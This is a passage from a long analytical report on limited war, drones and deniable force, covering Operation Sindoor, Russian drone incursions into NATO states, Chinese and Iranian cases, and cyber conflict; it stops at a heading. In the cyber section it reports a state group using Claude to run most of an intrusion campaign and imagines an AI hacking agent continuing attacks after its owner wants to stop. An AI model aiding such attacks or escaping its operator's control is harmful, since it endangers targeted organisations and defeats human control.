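India's army says it used AI widely. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the fighting, briefed reporters on it in October 2025. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), the army combined about 23 applications to produce one picture of the battlefield and used AI to merge data from many sensors. Small language models helped sort that data, and AI tools helped assess threats and review the previous three hours. A weather program let artillery fire more accurately at long range. Another program, trained on about 26 years of electronic intelligence, tracked the movements of Pakistani sensors and identified the units they belonged to. Sahni said humans stayed in the loop throughout.

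Sahni claimed the tracking program was over 90% accurate, according to Rediff, or 94% accurate, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*. Neither report defines accuracy, though ThePrint suggests that it means placing a gun or missile unit correctly along the border. Even then, a program with high accuracy can make many errors. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 signals, 20 of them from missile batteries, software that classified 94% of each group correctly would find about 19 of the batteries but also label about 59 other signals as batteries, so about three of every four alerts would be wrong. Nobody outside the Indian military has confirmed the program's actual accuracy.

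Pakistan's claims about AI are vaguer. Air force officials speaking on background told Dawn that AI helped to direct 42 fighters on 7 May by processing data from satellites, radars, jammers and drones. Lead Pakistan's *CASS holds seminar on artificial intelligence* reports a claim by Asim Suleiman, a retired air marshal who heads a think tank in Lahore, that the operation combined AI with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and drones. In December 2025 Pakistan's air chief listed what had made the operation new. As reported by Geo News (2025), his list included space, electronic warfare, drones and loitering munitions, but not AI. The Swiss study attributes Pakistan's success on 7 May to a datalink and a long-range missile, neither of which requires AI.

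The targets also limit how much AI could have contributed. Muridke has been notorious for decades and runways are fixed, so cruise missiles needed only their coordinates. The Harpy homes in on radar transmissions, a method much older than modern machine learning. Neither Clary nor Ladwig credits AI with any effect on the fighting. AI may have helped to find mobile Pakistani radars and guns, and to aim long-range artillery.

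AI may have mattered more in defence. India's army coordinated its anti-aircraft guns and short-range missiles through an automated network called Akashteer. According to Ladwig, the army and air force networks merged optical sensors, brief radar sweeps, intercepted signals and civilian reports into one picture, which let crews keep their radars mostly off. How much machine learning this involved is not public. If AI did help, it probably helped keep the conflict small, because a government has less to avenge when its bases have lost no aircraft.

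An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post (2026) says AI played a "central and openly declared role on both sides", but then says that Pakistan avoided open declarations. Its claims about fakes are better supported. An AI-made video of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat reached millions of people before fact-checkers exposed it. The article attributes the video to Pakistani propaganda, which is odd because it embarrassed Pakistan. Much of the wartime misinformation was cruder. Indian channels reported that Karachi's port had been destroyed, and old footage of an explosion in Beirut circulated as an Indian airstrike.

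People commonly fear that AI speeds up decisions, and Asia Times argues that it leaves India and Pakistan less time to stop an escalation. Ladwig writes that the pace of India's operations cut decision cycles "to minutes" but gives no example of a political decision made that fast. India took 15 days to respond to the Pahalgam attack and most of a night to respond to each drone raid. Only in the early hours of 10 May did the fighting move fast enough to confuse the two governments about who was responding to whom, and missiles could have caused that confusion without AI.

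### Did precision keep the conflict small?

Ladwig makes the most developed case that precise force made this limited war more likely. He calls India's approach "bounded punishment", meaning a series of precise strikes over several days, heavier than a symbolic raid but limited in scope, length and targets. This approach depends on accurate weapons, good intelligence and a political agreement on where to stop. Without standoff missiles, India could have hit Muridke only by flying deep into defended airspace, and a captured pilot might then have dominated the crisis, as one did in 2019.

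Ladwig acknowledges that he infers the political limits from the pattern of targets, because the records of the decisions are closed. But a government that improvised and then stopped would have left much the same pattern. White, writing four days after the ceasefire, thought much of the campaign was improvised and urged "considerable skepticism" toward both sides' claims to have managed the risks. An Indian defence attaché later said that the air force lost jets on 7 May because of political limits on targets. Senior commanders denied any political interference, and the Swiss study suggests that the armed forces may have set the limits themselves. The restraint on the opening night therefore seems to have been deliberate, but the evidence for a plan covering all four days is weaker.

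India's limits on targets also loosened. On 7 May its rule was to hit no military targets. By the morning of 8 May it was attacking air-defence radars, and two days later it was hitting air bases, one close enough to Islamabad for the blasts to wake people there. Precision didn't prevent this expansion, but it did keep deaths down, which probably made it easier for both governments to stop.

India's leaders would almost certainly have ordered some kind of attack after Pahalgam with whatever weapons they had. The new weapons made the operation larger, from one site in 2019 to nine in a single night in 2025. The simplified version of Powell's model predicts this, since a state uses more force when its weapons are safer.

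The four days of fighting fit poorly with Lin-Greenberg's idea of remote-controlled restraint. India did not retaliate for the loss of at least two crewed jets, but it did retaliate for drone attacks that had hit almost nothing. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, described the strikes on the air bases as a message sent after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones. The comparison is imperfect because India lost the jets while attacking and their pilots survived. The wargames also never made players the target of a drone attack, as India was. In this case, though, cheap, uncrewed and ineffective drone raids still drew a much heavier response.

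### Whose turn was it?

White gives a different account of what drones did. White suggests that the two militaries roughly agree on how escalatory each weapon is. Artillery fire across the Line of Control hardly counts because both sides are used to it. Ballistic missiles are the most escalatory because they are fast and destructive and might foreshadow nuclear use, and cruise missiles rank slightly below them. Drones fall in a "murky middle ground", where a raid could be harassment, reconnaissance or the start of something bigger.

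The events of 8 May fit this well. India believed it was answering a Pakistani attack in kind. Pakistan had publicly denied making one, so its people saw an unprovoked Indian raid, and the army's spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Clary reports that some Pakistani elites complained that day that their government should have hit back the night before. Even a Pakistani who believed the Indian account might have objected to the choice of cities, since Pakistan's drones had gone to fairly small ones and India's to Lahore and Karachi. *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), by a former Pakistani air-defence officer, calls Pakistan's conduct "measured, proportionate", and India described its own strikes in nearly the same words.

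This also complicates Carson's argument that secrecy helps rivals avoid escalation. When Pakistan denied India's 2016 raid, it spared itself from having to respond. In 2025 Pakistan denied its own attack, which couldn't spare India from having to respond because Indian gunners had been filmed firing at the drones all night. The denial also made India's response look less like retaliation. Deniability seems to calm a crisis when the victim goes along with it, but to make the crisis worse when the victim does not.

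Drones explain only part of this. White himself notes that neither military reacted to the nightly raids with extreme alarm. The choice of targets raised the stakes more than the use of drones did, because attacking air-defence radars, with any weapon, is a usual first step towards a larger attack. Clary concludes that the two sides sometimes missed the level of escalation they intended, but neither overshot it by several levels. The move to ballistic missiles on the last night looks deliberate. Clary suggests that Pakistan's strange claim that Indian missiles had landed in India may have been a pretext for it, though Pakistan might also have misread signs of a coming attack.

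The drones probably helped keep the exchange going from 7 to 9 May, when it might otherwise have stopped, but they do not explain its most dangerous escalation. White fears that in the next conflict a drone might disable a critical radar while false reports are spreading.

### The phone calls

India says the two countries' military headquarters arranged the ceasefire directly with each other. Trump says the United States mediated it and that trade concessions helped, and India denies both claims. Clary gives Washington a major role, especially in the final hours, and doubts that any other government involved was as effective.

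The sequence of events supports a narrower claim than Trump's. Vance's call to Modi did not prevent the worst night of the conflict, which began within hours. Rubio called Munir after the first wave of strikes, and Pakistan started asking for a ceasefire soon afterward. Because the strikes and the offer of a way out came within the same few hours, nobody can say which persuaded Munir. Rubio also offered American help in starting talks with India, which Pakistan has long wanted over Kashmir and India has long refused. India immediately rejected the American statement that it had agreed to broad talks at a neutral site.

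The reason Washington stepped in is clearer. On 8 May Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", but the next day he phoned Modi. Washington changed course because it feared where the fighting was heading, and it did so before Pakistan's announcement about its nuclear command, which was withdrawn after about three hours. This fits the brinkmanship reading, since the danger itself brought in an outsider who wanted the fighting to stop. Akhtar goes further, calling limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan a "dangerous illusion" and arguing that there is no real room to contain a conflict once it has crossed certain thresholds. But India struck Pakistan's air bases on 10 May and the two sides agreed on a ceasefire that afternoon, which suggests there was some room to contain the conflict in 2025, even if neither side knew how much.

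Political choice mattered too. If the Swiss study is right about how dominant India was by 10 May, India could have kept fighting, but it stopped. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have felt it had answered India simply by launching its missiles, before it knew whether they had hit anything. Technology gave both governments something to show their publics, but the fighting ended because they were willing to settle for that.

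### Since the ceasefire

Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said in a televised address that India would answer any new terrorist attack on its own terms, would not yield to nuclear blackmail, and would not distinguish between terrorists and governments that sponsor them. Ladwig sees this period as the start of a pattern rather than a settled doctrine, but expects India to treat future attacks as inseparable from Pakistani state support. That would further lower India's threshold for force and let a handful of gunmen decide when the next conflict starts. White points out that Muridke and Bahawalpur were the easiest targets to justify. Having already struck them, India might next feel driven to hit Pakistani intelligence or military sites from the outset.

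No comparable crisis has followed in the 18 months since. The largest known breach of the truce came on 17 July 2026, when Indian troops in Rajouri fired at suspected infiltrators and took small-arms fire from across the Line of Control, as Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir* reports. It lasted about two hours, and India's NDTV called it the first major violation since May 2025, according to Kunitsyna (2026), writing for Russia's Vesti. The Keran valley, also on the line, had a record 50,000 summer tourists, which Hindustan Times' *Peace dividend* (2026) credits to quiet borders, new roads and cheap homestays. Indian soldiers were still firing at suspicious movement in Poonch in mid-November, according to IANS's *Army opens fire after suspicious movement along LoC in J&K's Poonch* (2026).

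Drones have become a routine part of this friction. On 31 July Indian troops shot one down near a security installation in Akhnoor and found a memory card, on which it may have been storing pictures. Official sources cited in *Drone shot down over Akhnoor, along LoC* (Kandhari, 2026) counted about a dozen drone incursions and infiltration attempts in the Jammu region since June. *Suspected Pak drones sighted along LoC in Rajouri, search operation launched* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that soldiers in Rajouri drove off several more with gunfire in late August. According to Indian officials cited in *Pakistan ramps up drone activity along LoC amid growing pressure to infiltrate* (Nanjappa, 2026), the drones smuggle weapons and drugs and scout for gaps in the patrols.

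These reports come from one side and describe small aircraft, some of which may belong to smugglers. None of the incidents led to a strike, as Lin-Greenberg's wargames would predict when a drone is shot down. They also involved far fewer drones than the several hundred flown in a single night. The aircraft may be getting bigger, though. In August, Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) cited Indian intelligence as saying that Pakistan had placed Turkish TB2s near the line, with ground stations around Muzaffarabad and Kotli that would let them stay over the border area for longer.

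Pakistan has also set up dedicated rocket formations and expanded its guided rockets. According to Dawn, the aim is to make India less sure it could control an escalation, without trying to match India's forces. India's army said in October 2025 that it would have its own large language model working within six months. India's programmes are aimed at China as much as at Pakistan, but South Asian Voices (2026) warns that neighbours may respond by expanding theirs, whatever India intends. *One year after their brief war* (Bhatnagar, 2026) finds that trust between India and Pakistan is still low.

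The conflict's most consequential lessons may be tactical. India lost aircraft on 7 May because it did not attack Pakistan's air defences, and Ladwig advises planners to have forces ready to suppress them from the start. White expects that Pakistan, having had its radars and airfields hit, will mobilise earlier next time and escalate faster. Each change makes military sense, but if both governments adopt them, the next conflict would open with attacks on air defences, which in 2025 came only after a night of drones. Pakistan would then have less reason to believe that India meant to stop there.

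## Drones and other deniable force in gray-zone rivalries

The drone flights that Indian soldiers fire on along the Line of Control belong to a much larger class of incidents, in which one state pressures another without openly attacking it. Russian drones cross into Poland and Romania, Chinese drones circle Taiwan, and government hackers break into rivals' networks all the time. If cheap, uncrewed tools make limited force more common, the change should appear in these incidents first. It is hard to measure, though, because it isn't always clear whether an incident was an attack.

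Research on the gray zone describes a challenger who wants something the defender would fight to keep, such as control of a reef. The challenger advances in small, ambiguous steps and relies on the defender's reluctance to start a war over any one of them. Schelling called this salami tactics and illustrated it with a child who is told to stay out of the water. The child sits and dips in its feet, then stands, then wades, and the parent never finds the moment to object.

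Suppose the defender values the whole prize at 100 and expects to lose 30 by resisting, including the risk of a larger war. If the challenger tries to take everything at once, the defender should resist. If the challenger takes a slice worth 5, and the defender sees a probability *q* that the rest will follow, the defender expects to lose 5 + 95*q* by doing nothing. That exceeds 30 only when *q* is above about 26%, so the challenger needs to keep *q* below that level. Ambiguity about who acted, or whether the act was intentional, helps it do so.

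Uncrewed systems make it especially easy to hide intent. When three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, it was hard to believe that all three pilots were lost. But jamming and damage do send drones off course, so a deliberate drone incursion looks much like an accident. Drones are also cheap enough to send again after the defender destroys a few.

In *The Shadow of Deterrence*, Gannon, Gartzke, Lindsay and Schram argue that some challengers choose low-level conflict because they are deterred from anything larger. On that view, a state that sends drones over a border might otherwise have sent troops, so a rise in gray-zone incidents could accompany a lower risk of war.

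AI plays little part in recorded drone incidents. Most of the Russian drones that reach NATO territory are Shahed-type attack drones or cheap Gerbera decoys, and neither needs AI to cross a border. AI matters more in the interceptors that defenders have begun to buy and in cyberattacks.

### Russian drones over NATO's eastern border

Nearly every count shows a sharp rise since 2025, although the counts measure different things. An analysis in Fortune (2026) lists four Russian violations of NATO airspace in 2022, five in 2023, six in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and concludes that they have become "a sustained pattern of pressure". The 2022 figure includes flights into Sweden, which joined NATO only in 2024. The 2025 figure must leave out many incidents. That year, Romania recorded nine drone entries, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counts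 nine incidents in the Baltic states. Those would already total 18 without any in Poland.

Romania publishes the most useful figures. Its defence ministry recorded seven unauthorised drone entries in 2024, nine in 2025, and 24 in 2026 by 20 August, according to Defence Matters' *Russian Drone Incursions Put NATO's South-Eastern Flank Under Sustained Pressure* (2026). The Warsaw research centre OSW reports in *Więcej chęci niż środków. Rumunia wobec zagrożenia dronowego* (2026) that the 2026 total had reached 30 by 27 September, more than 60% of all entries since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A few of the drones were Ukrainian.

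Drone entries into Romania may have risen because Russia is attacking the Ukrainian ports across the Danube more often, rather than because Moscow has become more willing to violate NATO's airspace. Romania scrambled aircraft over drones 12 times in 2024, 21 times in 2025 and 43 times by 20 August 2026, which works out at 0.58, 0.43 and 0.56 entries per scramble. If scrambles roughly follow Russian attacks on the ports, the share of attacks that spill over has hardly changed. But if Romania now also scrambles more readily, that share has risen, so the figures don't rule out a change of policy in Moscow.

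Poland's worst night of drone incursions, 10 September 2025, is harder to explain as drones drifting off course. Before then, the conflict-monitoring group ACLED (2025) had recorded only four incidents in Polish airspace during the whole war. That night at least 19 drones entered, and Polish and Dutch fighters destroyed three, according to ABC News (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026) reports that four of about 20 were destroyed. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can invoke when it feels threatened (Euronews, 2026). Article 5, the promise of collective defence, was not invoked.

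On 20 November 2026 two missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland. The Moscow Times' *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, identified one as a Kh-101 cruise missile. He said the timing was no accident, since Ukraine's allies were about to begin military exercises in Poland with several defence ministers present. NATO called it a "grave violation", according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026). The timing suggests intent, but Russia fires on western Ukraine so often that a stray missile could coincide with almost any event.

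Farther north, many of the drones that enter the Baltic states and Finland come from Ukraine, a friendly country. Ukraine sends long-range drones against Russia's Baltic oil ports, and Russian jamming diverts some of them. ACLED (2026) counted at least a dozen that strayed into the Baltic states and Finland in May 2026 alone. A rise in incidents there partly reflects more Ukrainian attacks.

### Who sent it, and did they mean to?

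Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026) wrote the fullest account of suspected drone flights farther west, *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). They split attribution into three questions that each need a different kind of evidence: whether the hardware is Russian, who launched it and from where, and whether the Kremlin is directing a campaign.

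Wreckage usually shows who built a drone. On 11 August 2026 Romanian navy divers destroyed two drones found drifting near an offshore gas project. The military identified them as Gerberas, and Ukraine confirmed that they were not its own. But knowing who built a drone doesn't always show who is to blame. When a Ukrainian drone crashes in Latvia because Russia jammed its navigation, the wreckage implicates Ukraine even though Russia caused the crash.

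Wreckage can also leave the launch site in doubt. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant and briefly halved the country's output. The Houthis, Yemen's Iranian-backed rebels, claimed the attack. Saudi Arabia displayed the debris, the United States released satellite photographs, and both argued that the weapons were Iranian and had come from the north, not from Yemen, which lies to the south. Britain, France and Germany also blamed Iran, which denied it. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia bombed Iran in response. The case suggests that good attribution does not by itself lead to retaliation.

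The evidence on the western European sightings is much thinner. Drones, or reports of them, closed Copenhagen's airport for four hours on 22 September 2025 and disrupted 190 flights. Others appeared near air bases that store American nuclear bombs. Edwards and his co-authors judge it "highly likely" that the Kremlin ran a campaign, and likely that ships linked to Russia launched some of the drones. They rely on a match between the sightings and the ships' tracks, as well as event data, press reports and interviews with officials. They accept that confirming the link to ships would take evidence that is not yet public.

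Dronewatch, a group that investigates drone reports, published a rebuttal of the IISS report, which The Insider summarises in *IISS report linking Russia's "shadow fleet" to drones in Europe*. The IISS recorded 144 incidents in 13 countries, but nobody had a control signal, wreckage or video tying any drone to a ship. Some of the suspect ships were more than 100 kilometres away. One famous sighting, at the British air base at Lakenheath, turned out to be an American F-15. Searches of the Hav Dolphin, a ship that German authorities suspected, found nothing, as European Pravda's *Russia steps up surveillance of European military and nuclear sites* (2026) also notes.

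Dronewatch has the stronger argument about the ships. The IISS report itself describes Russian-linked traffic along these coasts as constant. If such a ship is within 100 kilometres of a given airport on seven nights out of ten, one will be "nearby" for about 70% of sightings, even if every sighting was really a star. An earlier Dronewatch investigation found no confirmed hostile or illegal drone in 55 of 61 cases. The IISS report replies that poor radar would leave most sightings unconfirmed anyway. That is true, but it also means the lack of confirmation isn't evidence for a Russian campaign.

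The evidence of Russian involvement is stronger for a drone that was jammed near the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle in February 2026. The Swedish military judged that it had come from a Russian spy ship, which is hard to reconcile with the report's statement that no European government has publicly attributed a drone sighting to Russia. The incident shows that Russia can launch drones from ships, but not that it sent one to Copenhagen.

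False alarms can also lead to escalation, because a government that treats a hobbyist's quadcopter as a Russian probe may respond to an attack that never happened. ACLED's December 2025 overview describes people mistaking helicopters and stars for drones, and says that most identification still depends on human observers. The Deep Cuts Commission, an arms control group, warns that governments raise the risk of escalation if they lump together routine military flights, deliberate signals and civilian drones.

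AI would make the launch question harder to answer, because a real drone that needed no control signal would lack one kind of proof that Dronewatch looked for.

### Taiwan, Japan and the South China Sea

China's drone flights are easier to attribute, since many of the aircraft are large military models that China makes little effort to disguise. Some have flown most of the way around Taiwan since 2023. Taiwan's defence ministry reported about 1,700 Chinese military aircraft of all types inside its air defence identification zone in 2023 and more than 3,000 in 2024. The zone extends well beyond Taiwan's airspace, so China can fly there every day without entering Taiwanese territory or breaking a clear rule. This is a slow form of gray-zone pressure, in which any single flight matters less than people gradually ceasing to notice the flights.

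In August 2022, small civilian drones from the Chinese coast filmed Taiwanese soldiers on Kinmen, an island group a few kilometres from the mainland. One video showed soldiers throwing stones at a drone. On 1 September, after warnings, Taiwan's forces shot one down for the first time. China did not retaliate, and would have had trouble justifying retaliation, since the drone supposedly belonged to a private citizen. In this case deniability protected the defender, because an attacker that disowns a drone gives up the right to object when someone destroys it.

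In 2013, after a Chinese military drone flew near the Senkaku islands, which both Japan and China claim, Japan considered a policy of shooting down drones that entered its airspace. China's defence ministry said it would treat a shootdown as an act of war. The threat may have been a bluff, but it shows that a government can try to protect a drone as though it had a pilot aboard. Japan loosened its rules for firing on uncrewed aircraft in 2023.

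Two incidents in the South China Sea allow a comparison between force against drones and force against crews. In December 2016 a Chinese warship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines while its mother ship was close by. China returned it within a week, after the United States protested. In June 2024 Chinese coast guard personnel with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. A few weeks earlier, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had said that if a wilful act killed a Filipino, it would come very close to an act of war. The most dangerous moment in the dispute was a close-range fight between people, and Marcos's warning concerned a death.

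### When the wreck is a drone and when it is a jet

Two pairs of real incidents closely resemble the Dakastan wargame, in which teams that lost a crew chose strikes and teams that lost a drone did not.

On 16 October 2015 Turkey shot down a drone that had crossed from Syria, where Russia was bombing rebels. American officials believed it was Russian. Moscow said that all its aircraft were accounted for, and the matter ended there. On 24 November Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber that Turkey said had been in its airspace for 17 seconds. Syrian rebels killed the pilot as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt.

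When Turkey shot down a Russian warplane near the Syrian border in November 2015, Vladimir Putin called it a stab in the back. Russia moved S-400 air-defence missiles to its base in Syria, banned Turkish fruit and vegetables, and stopped charter flights that had brought Turkey millions of tourists. The quarrel lasted until Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, expressed regret the following June.

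The two shootdowns involved the same countries, border and war, so the comparison is unusually close. But the jet differed from the drone in several ways: two Russians died, the jet was far more valuable, and Russia could not have denied owning it. Shooting down the jet caused a much worse crisis, but Russia still did not attack Turkey, so these two cases can show that drones make crises milder but not that they prevent wars.

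On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it was in Iranian airspace. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American plane nearby with about 35 people aboard. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called them off. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which was "not proportionate" to the loss of a drone. He also said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

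American forces instead carried out a cyberattack that reportedly disabled computers Iran used to control missile launches and a database it used to plan attacks on tankers. Iran's communications minister said that American attacks had not succeeded. Like Pakistan after the 2016 raid, Iran denied being hurt and so had no need to retaliate.

Trump's account supports Lin-Greenberg's theory, because the drone's lack of a crew made him less willing to strike. But he said he cancelled because of the number of Iranians who would die. That reason would have been much weaker if planners had offered him weapons that could destroy the same sites and kill five people, so better precision could have made him more willing to strike.

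What followed shows how a death can change the response. On 27 December 2019 a rocket attack by an Iranian-backed militia killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed the militia within two days, and on 3 January 2020 a Reaper drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most important general. Iran answered openly with ballistic missiles against a base that housed American troops. The absence of a pilot did not make the killing any less serious to Iran's leaders. Using an uncrewed aircraft reduces anger over its loss but seems to do very little to reduce anger over the people it kills.

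In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg considers how a drone might have changed a 1960 crisis, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. He thinks that with a drone, both governments would have said nothing and the summit would have gone ahead. That is plausible, though the Soviets might still have displayed the wreckage. Lin-Greenberg also notes that in 2025 NATO countries tried to shoot down Russian drones but only escorted the Russian jets over Estonia. Removing the crew makes governments more willing to order an intrusion, but it also makes their rivals more willing to shoot the aircraft down.

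### Thirty years of hacking

Cyberattacks give the longest record of deniable force between rivals. States have hacked each other since at least the 1990s. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011, involving only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals. The numbers have since grown greatly, and most large intelligence services now hack routinely.

Hacking has seldom led to armed force. A rare exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis, one of which is that such conflict escalates within cyberspace "but not yet out of it". Healey and Jervis have also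 called hacking a "pressure release valve", because it lets a government act without using bombs. The American reply to Iran in June 2019 fits that description well.

This record may not carry over to drones. Most hacks have had small, reversible effects. Hacked companies often keep quiet, and a government that spies on other countries' networks can hardly call every intrusion an outrage. A drone that sets fire to a flat, by contrast, does permanent damage in front of witnesses. The record has also been calm partly because attackers have mostly avoided killing people.

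AI could upset the record by increasing the number of intrusions. If rivals carry out 1,000 serious intrusions a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of provoking armed retaliation, the chance of at least one such retaliation is about 1% a year. If AI agents let them attempt 50,000, and nothing else changes, the chance rises to about 39%. These figures are made up, but growth in volume is plausible. Anthropic, the American AI company, reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded.

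Defenders will also use AI, which should block many of the extra attempts. Lohn lists 44 ways AI may change cyber conflict and concludes that there is no single answer to whether it will favour attackers or defenders. Frequent intrusions could also dull the reaction to each one, as they seem to have done so far.

The other worry is loss of control, which has happened without AI. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software hidden in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It spread around the world, paralysed the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and hit Russian companies too. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia eight months later, and the United States imposed sanctions. Such a large runaway attack did not provoke military retaliation, which suggests that the threshold for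 retaliation is high.

NotPetya, however, spread indiscriminately and then died out. An AI agent that picks new targets and adapts when defenders block it could keep attacking after its owner wanted to stop. The owner could not then give the reassurance that Lonergan says deterrence requires, and the victim might read the continuing attacks as a decision to escalate. Nobody has yet seen two governments face this in a crisis, and thirty years of calm under human control provide little evidence about how it would go.

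### Open secrets, and defenders who shoot

In most of these cases the victim had a fair idea who was responsible. Edwards and colleagues report that many European governments informally believe Russia was behind some of the drone flights but have mostly avoided saying so in public. Officials told them that each government had concentrated on its own response and had not connected the incidents. That may fully explain the silence, but silence also spares a government from having to explain what it will do next, which fits Carson's theory of secrecy.

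Investigators can also be slow because proof is hard to get. The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026) reports that a Dutch research centre attributes 151 hostile operations in Europe since February 2022 to Russia. The centre includes only cases it can attribute "confidently", so it adds many of them late. Finnish authorities have a ship, its cargo and a broken undersea cable, but ACLED notes that they still haven't publicly called the damage intentional. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is looking for an excuse or for proof.

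If ambiguity works mainly as a shared excuse, it should stop working when staying quiet becomes more embarrassing than acting. That has begun to happen on NATO's eastern border. For years, governments there worried that debris from shooting down drones would hurt people, and that Russia would treat their countries as parties to the war. The first fear was reasonable, since the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish F-16, not a Russian drone, wrecked a house in the village of Wyryki on the night of 10 September 2025.

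Then letting drones through became more damaging. In May 2026 stray Ukrainian drones crashed at a Latvian oil facility, and the Latvian government fell. On 29 May a Russian drone hit an apartment building in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people. Iulian Chifu, a Romanian security analyst, told The Kyiv Independent that this was the breaking point for Romania. Romania and Lithuania had already passed laws that let their forces fire on intruding drones in peacetime.

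The table lists the main engagements. Its sources are The Kyiv Independent, Defence Matters, Dumitrescu's *Romanian Air Force shoots down three drones in three consecutive days* (2026), Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026), Vivdych's *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (2026) and, for the last entry, Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026).

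| Date | Place | What defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Sept 2025 | Poland | Jets shot down three or four of about 20 drones |
| Dec 2025 | Black Sea | Turkey shot down a drone approaching its airspace |
| 19 May 2026 | Estonia | A NATO jet shot down a drone, the first over Estonia |
| 8 June and 14 Aug 2026 | Latvia | Jets shot down one drone each time |
| 24–26 July 2026 | Romania | An F-16 shot down a drone on each of three days |
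| 20 Aug 2026 | Off Romania | An F-16 hit a sea drone carrying explosives |
| Nov 2026 | Lithuania | Jets tried twice to shoot down a drone and failed |
| 23–24 Nov 2026 | Poland | The military approved a shot, then held fire as the drone turned east |
| 27 Nov 2026 | Latvia | An interceptor drone took off and returned; the intruder's origin is unknown |

Pricop (2026) reports in *Defence Ministry* that by 19 October Romania had shot down six drones in 2026 and recovered 44 more drones or fragments. None of these engagements has led to fighting between Russia and NATO. The Baltic cases are poor evidence of Russian restraint, though, because those drones were most likely Ukrainian. The Polish and Romanian cases are better evidence, and Russia's denials help explain the restraint. ABC News reports that Russian officials have broadly denied responsibility for the incursions, so Moscow can't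 easily demand redress for drones it says it never sent.

Shooting down drones is also getting cheaper. A Sidewinder missile costs about $400,000 and a Shahed drone about $35,000. Poland, Romania and Lithuania are buying or testing Merops, an AI-driven system whose interceptor drones cost around $15,000. AI lowers the defender's threshold for firing in these cases, probably without much danger, because the defender destroys a machine over its own territory and risks no pilot. Poland's decision to hold fire in November suggests governments still decide case by case.

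Going after whoever launches the drones would be riskier than stopping the drones. Edwards and colleagues point out that the European Union's planned drone defences, however well they worked against drones, would have no authority over a ship that launches one. In September 2025, France seized a Russian-linked tanker, the Boracay, on suspicion that it had helped launch drones over Denmark. Such seizures are riskier because a tanker has a crew and Russia could escort it with warships.

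## AI-assisted strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2019 Donald Trump called off strikes on Iran because they might have killed 150 people. Six years later he bombed its nuclear sites, and in February 2026 he joined Israel in a war that killed Iran's supreme leader and still has no settlement. In the first weeks of that war the United States hit more than 300 targets a day with the help of AI targeting software.

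These strikes used AI software more heavily than any other campaign against a state, but they are only a partial test of the argument about limited war between rivals. The United States has nuclear weapons, and most experts believe Israel does too. Iran has none, and its partner Russia never promised to fight for it. Park counts a patron's nuclear weapons as a limit on violence, but Russia stayed out, so the attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

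### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, a day after the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israeli aircraft bombed nuclear sites, missile bases and air defences, while agents inside Iran launched drones they had smuggled in. Strikes on homes killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel. More than 1,000 people died in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

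The United States joined in for a single night, and its exchange with Iran was about as controlled as limited force gets. On 22 June seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the largest American bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The next day Iran gave warning and then fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar, killing no one. Trump thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

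The American strike hardly needed AI, because Western governments had known about Fordow since 2009 and the bombs steered to coordinates. Israel's targets were harder to find. An Israeli intelligence officer who helped choose them told reporters that AI had sorted through large amounts of data, in an effort that began the previous October. The officer's job was to list Iranian generals and work out where they spent their time. AI may have made it easier to kill the generals, though Israel also had spies and intercepted calls.

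### The war of 2026

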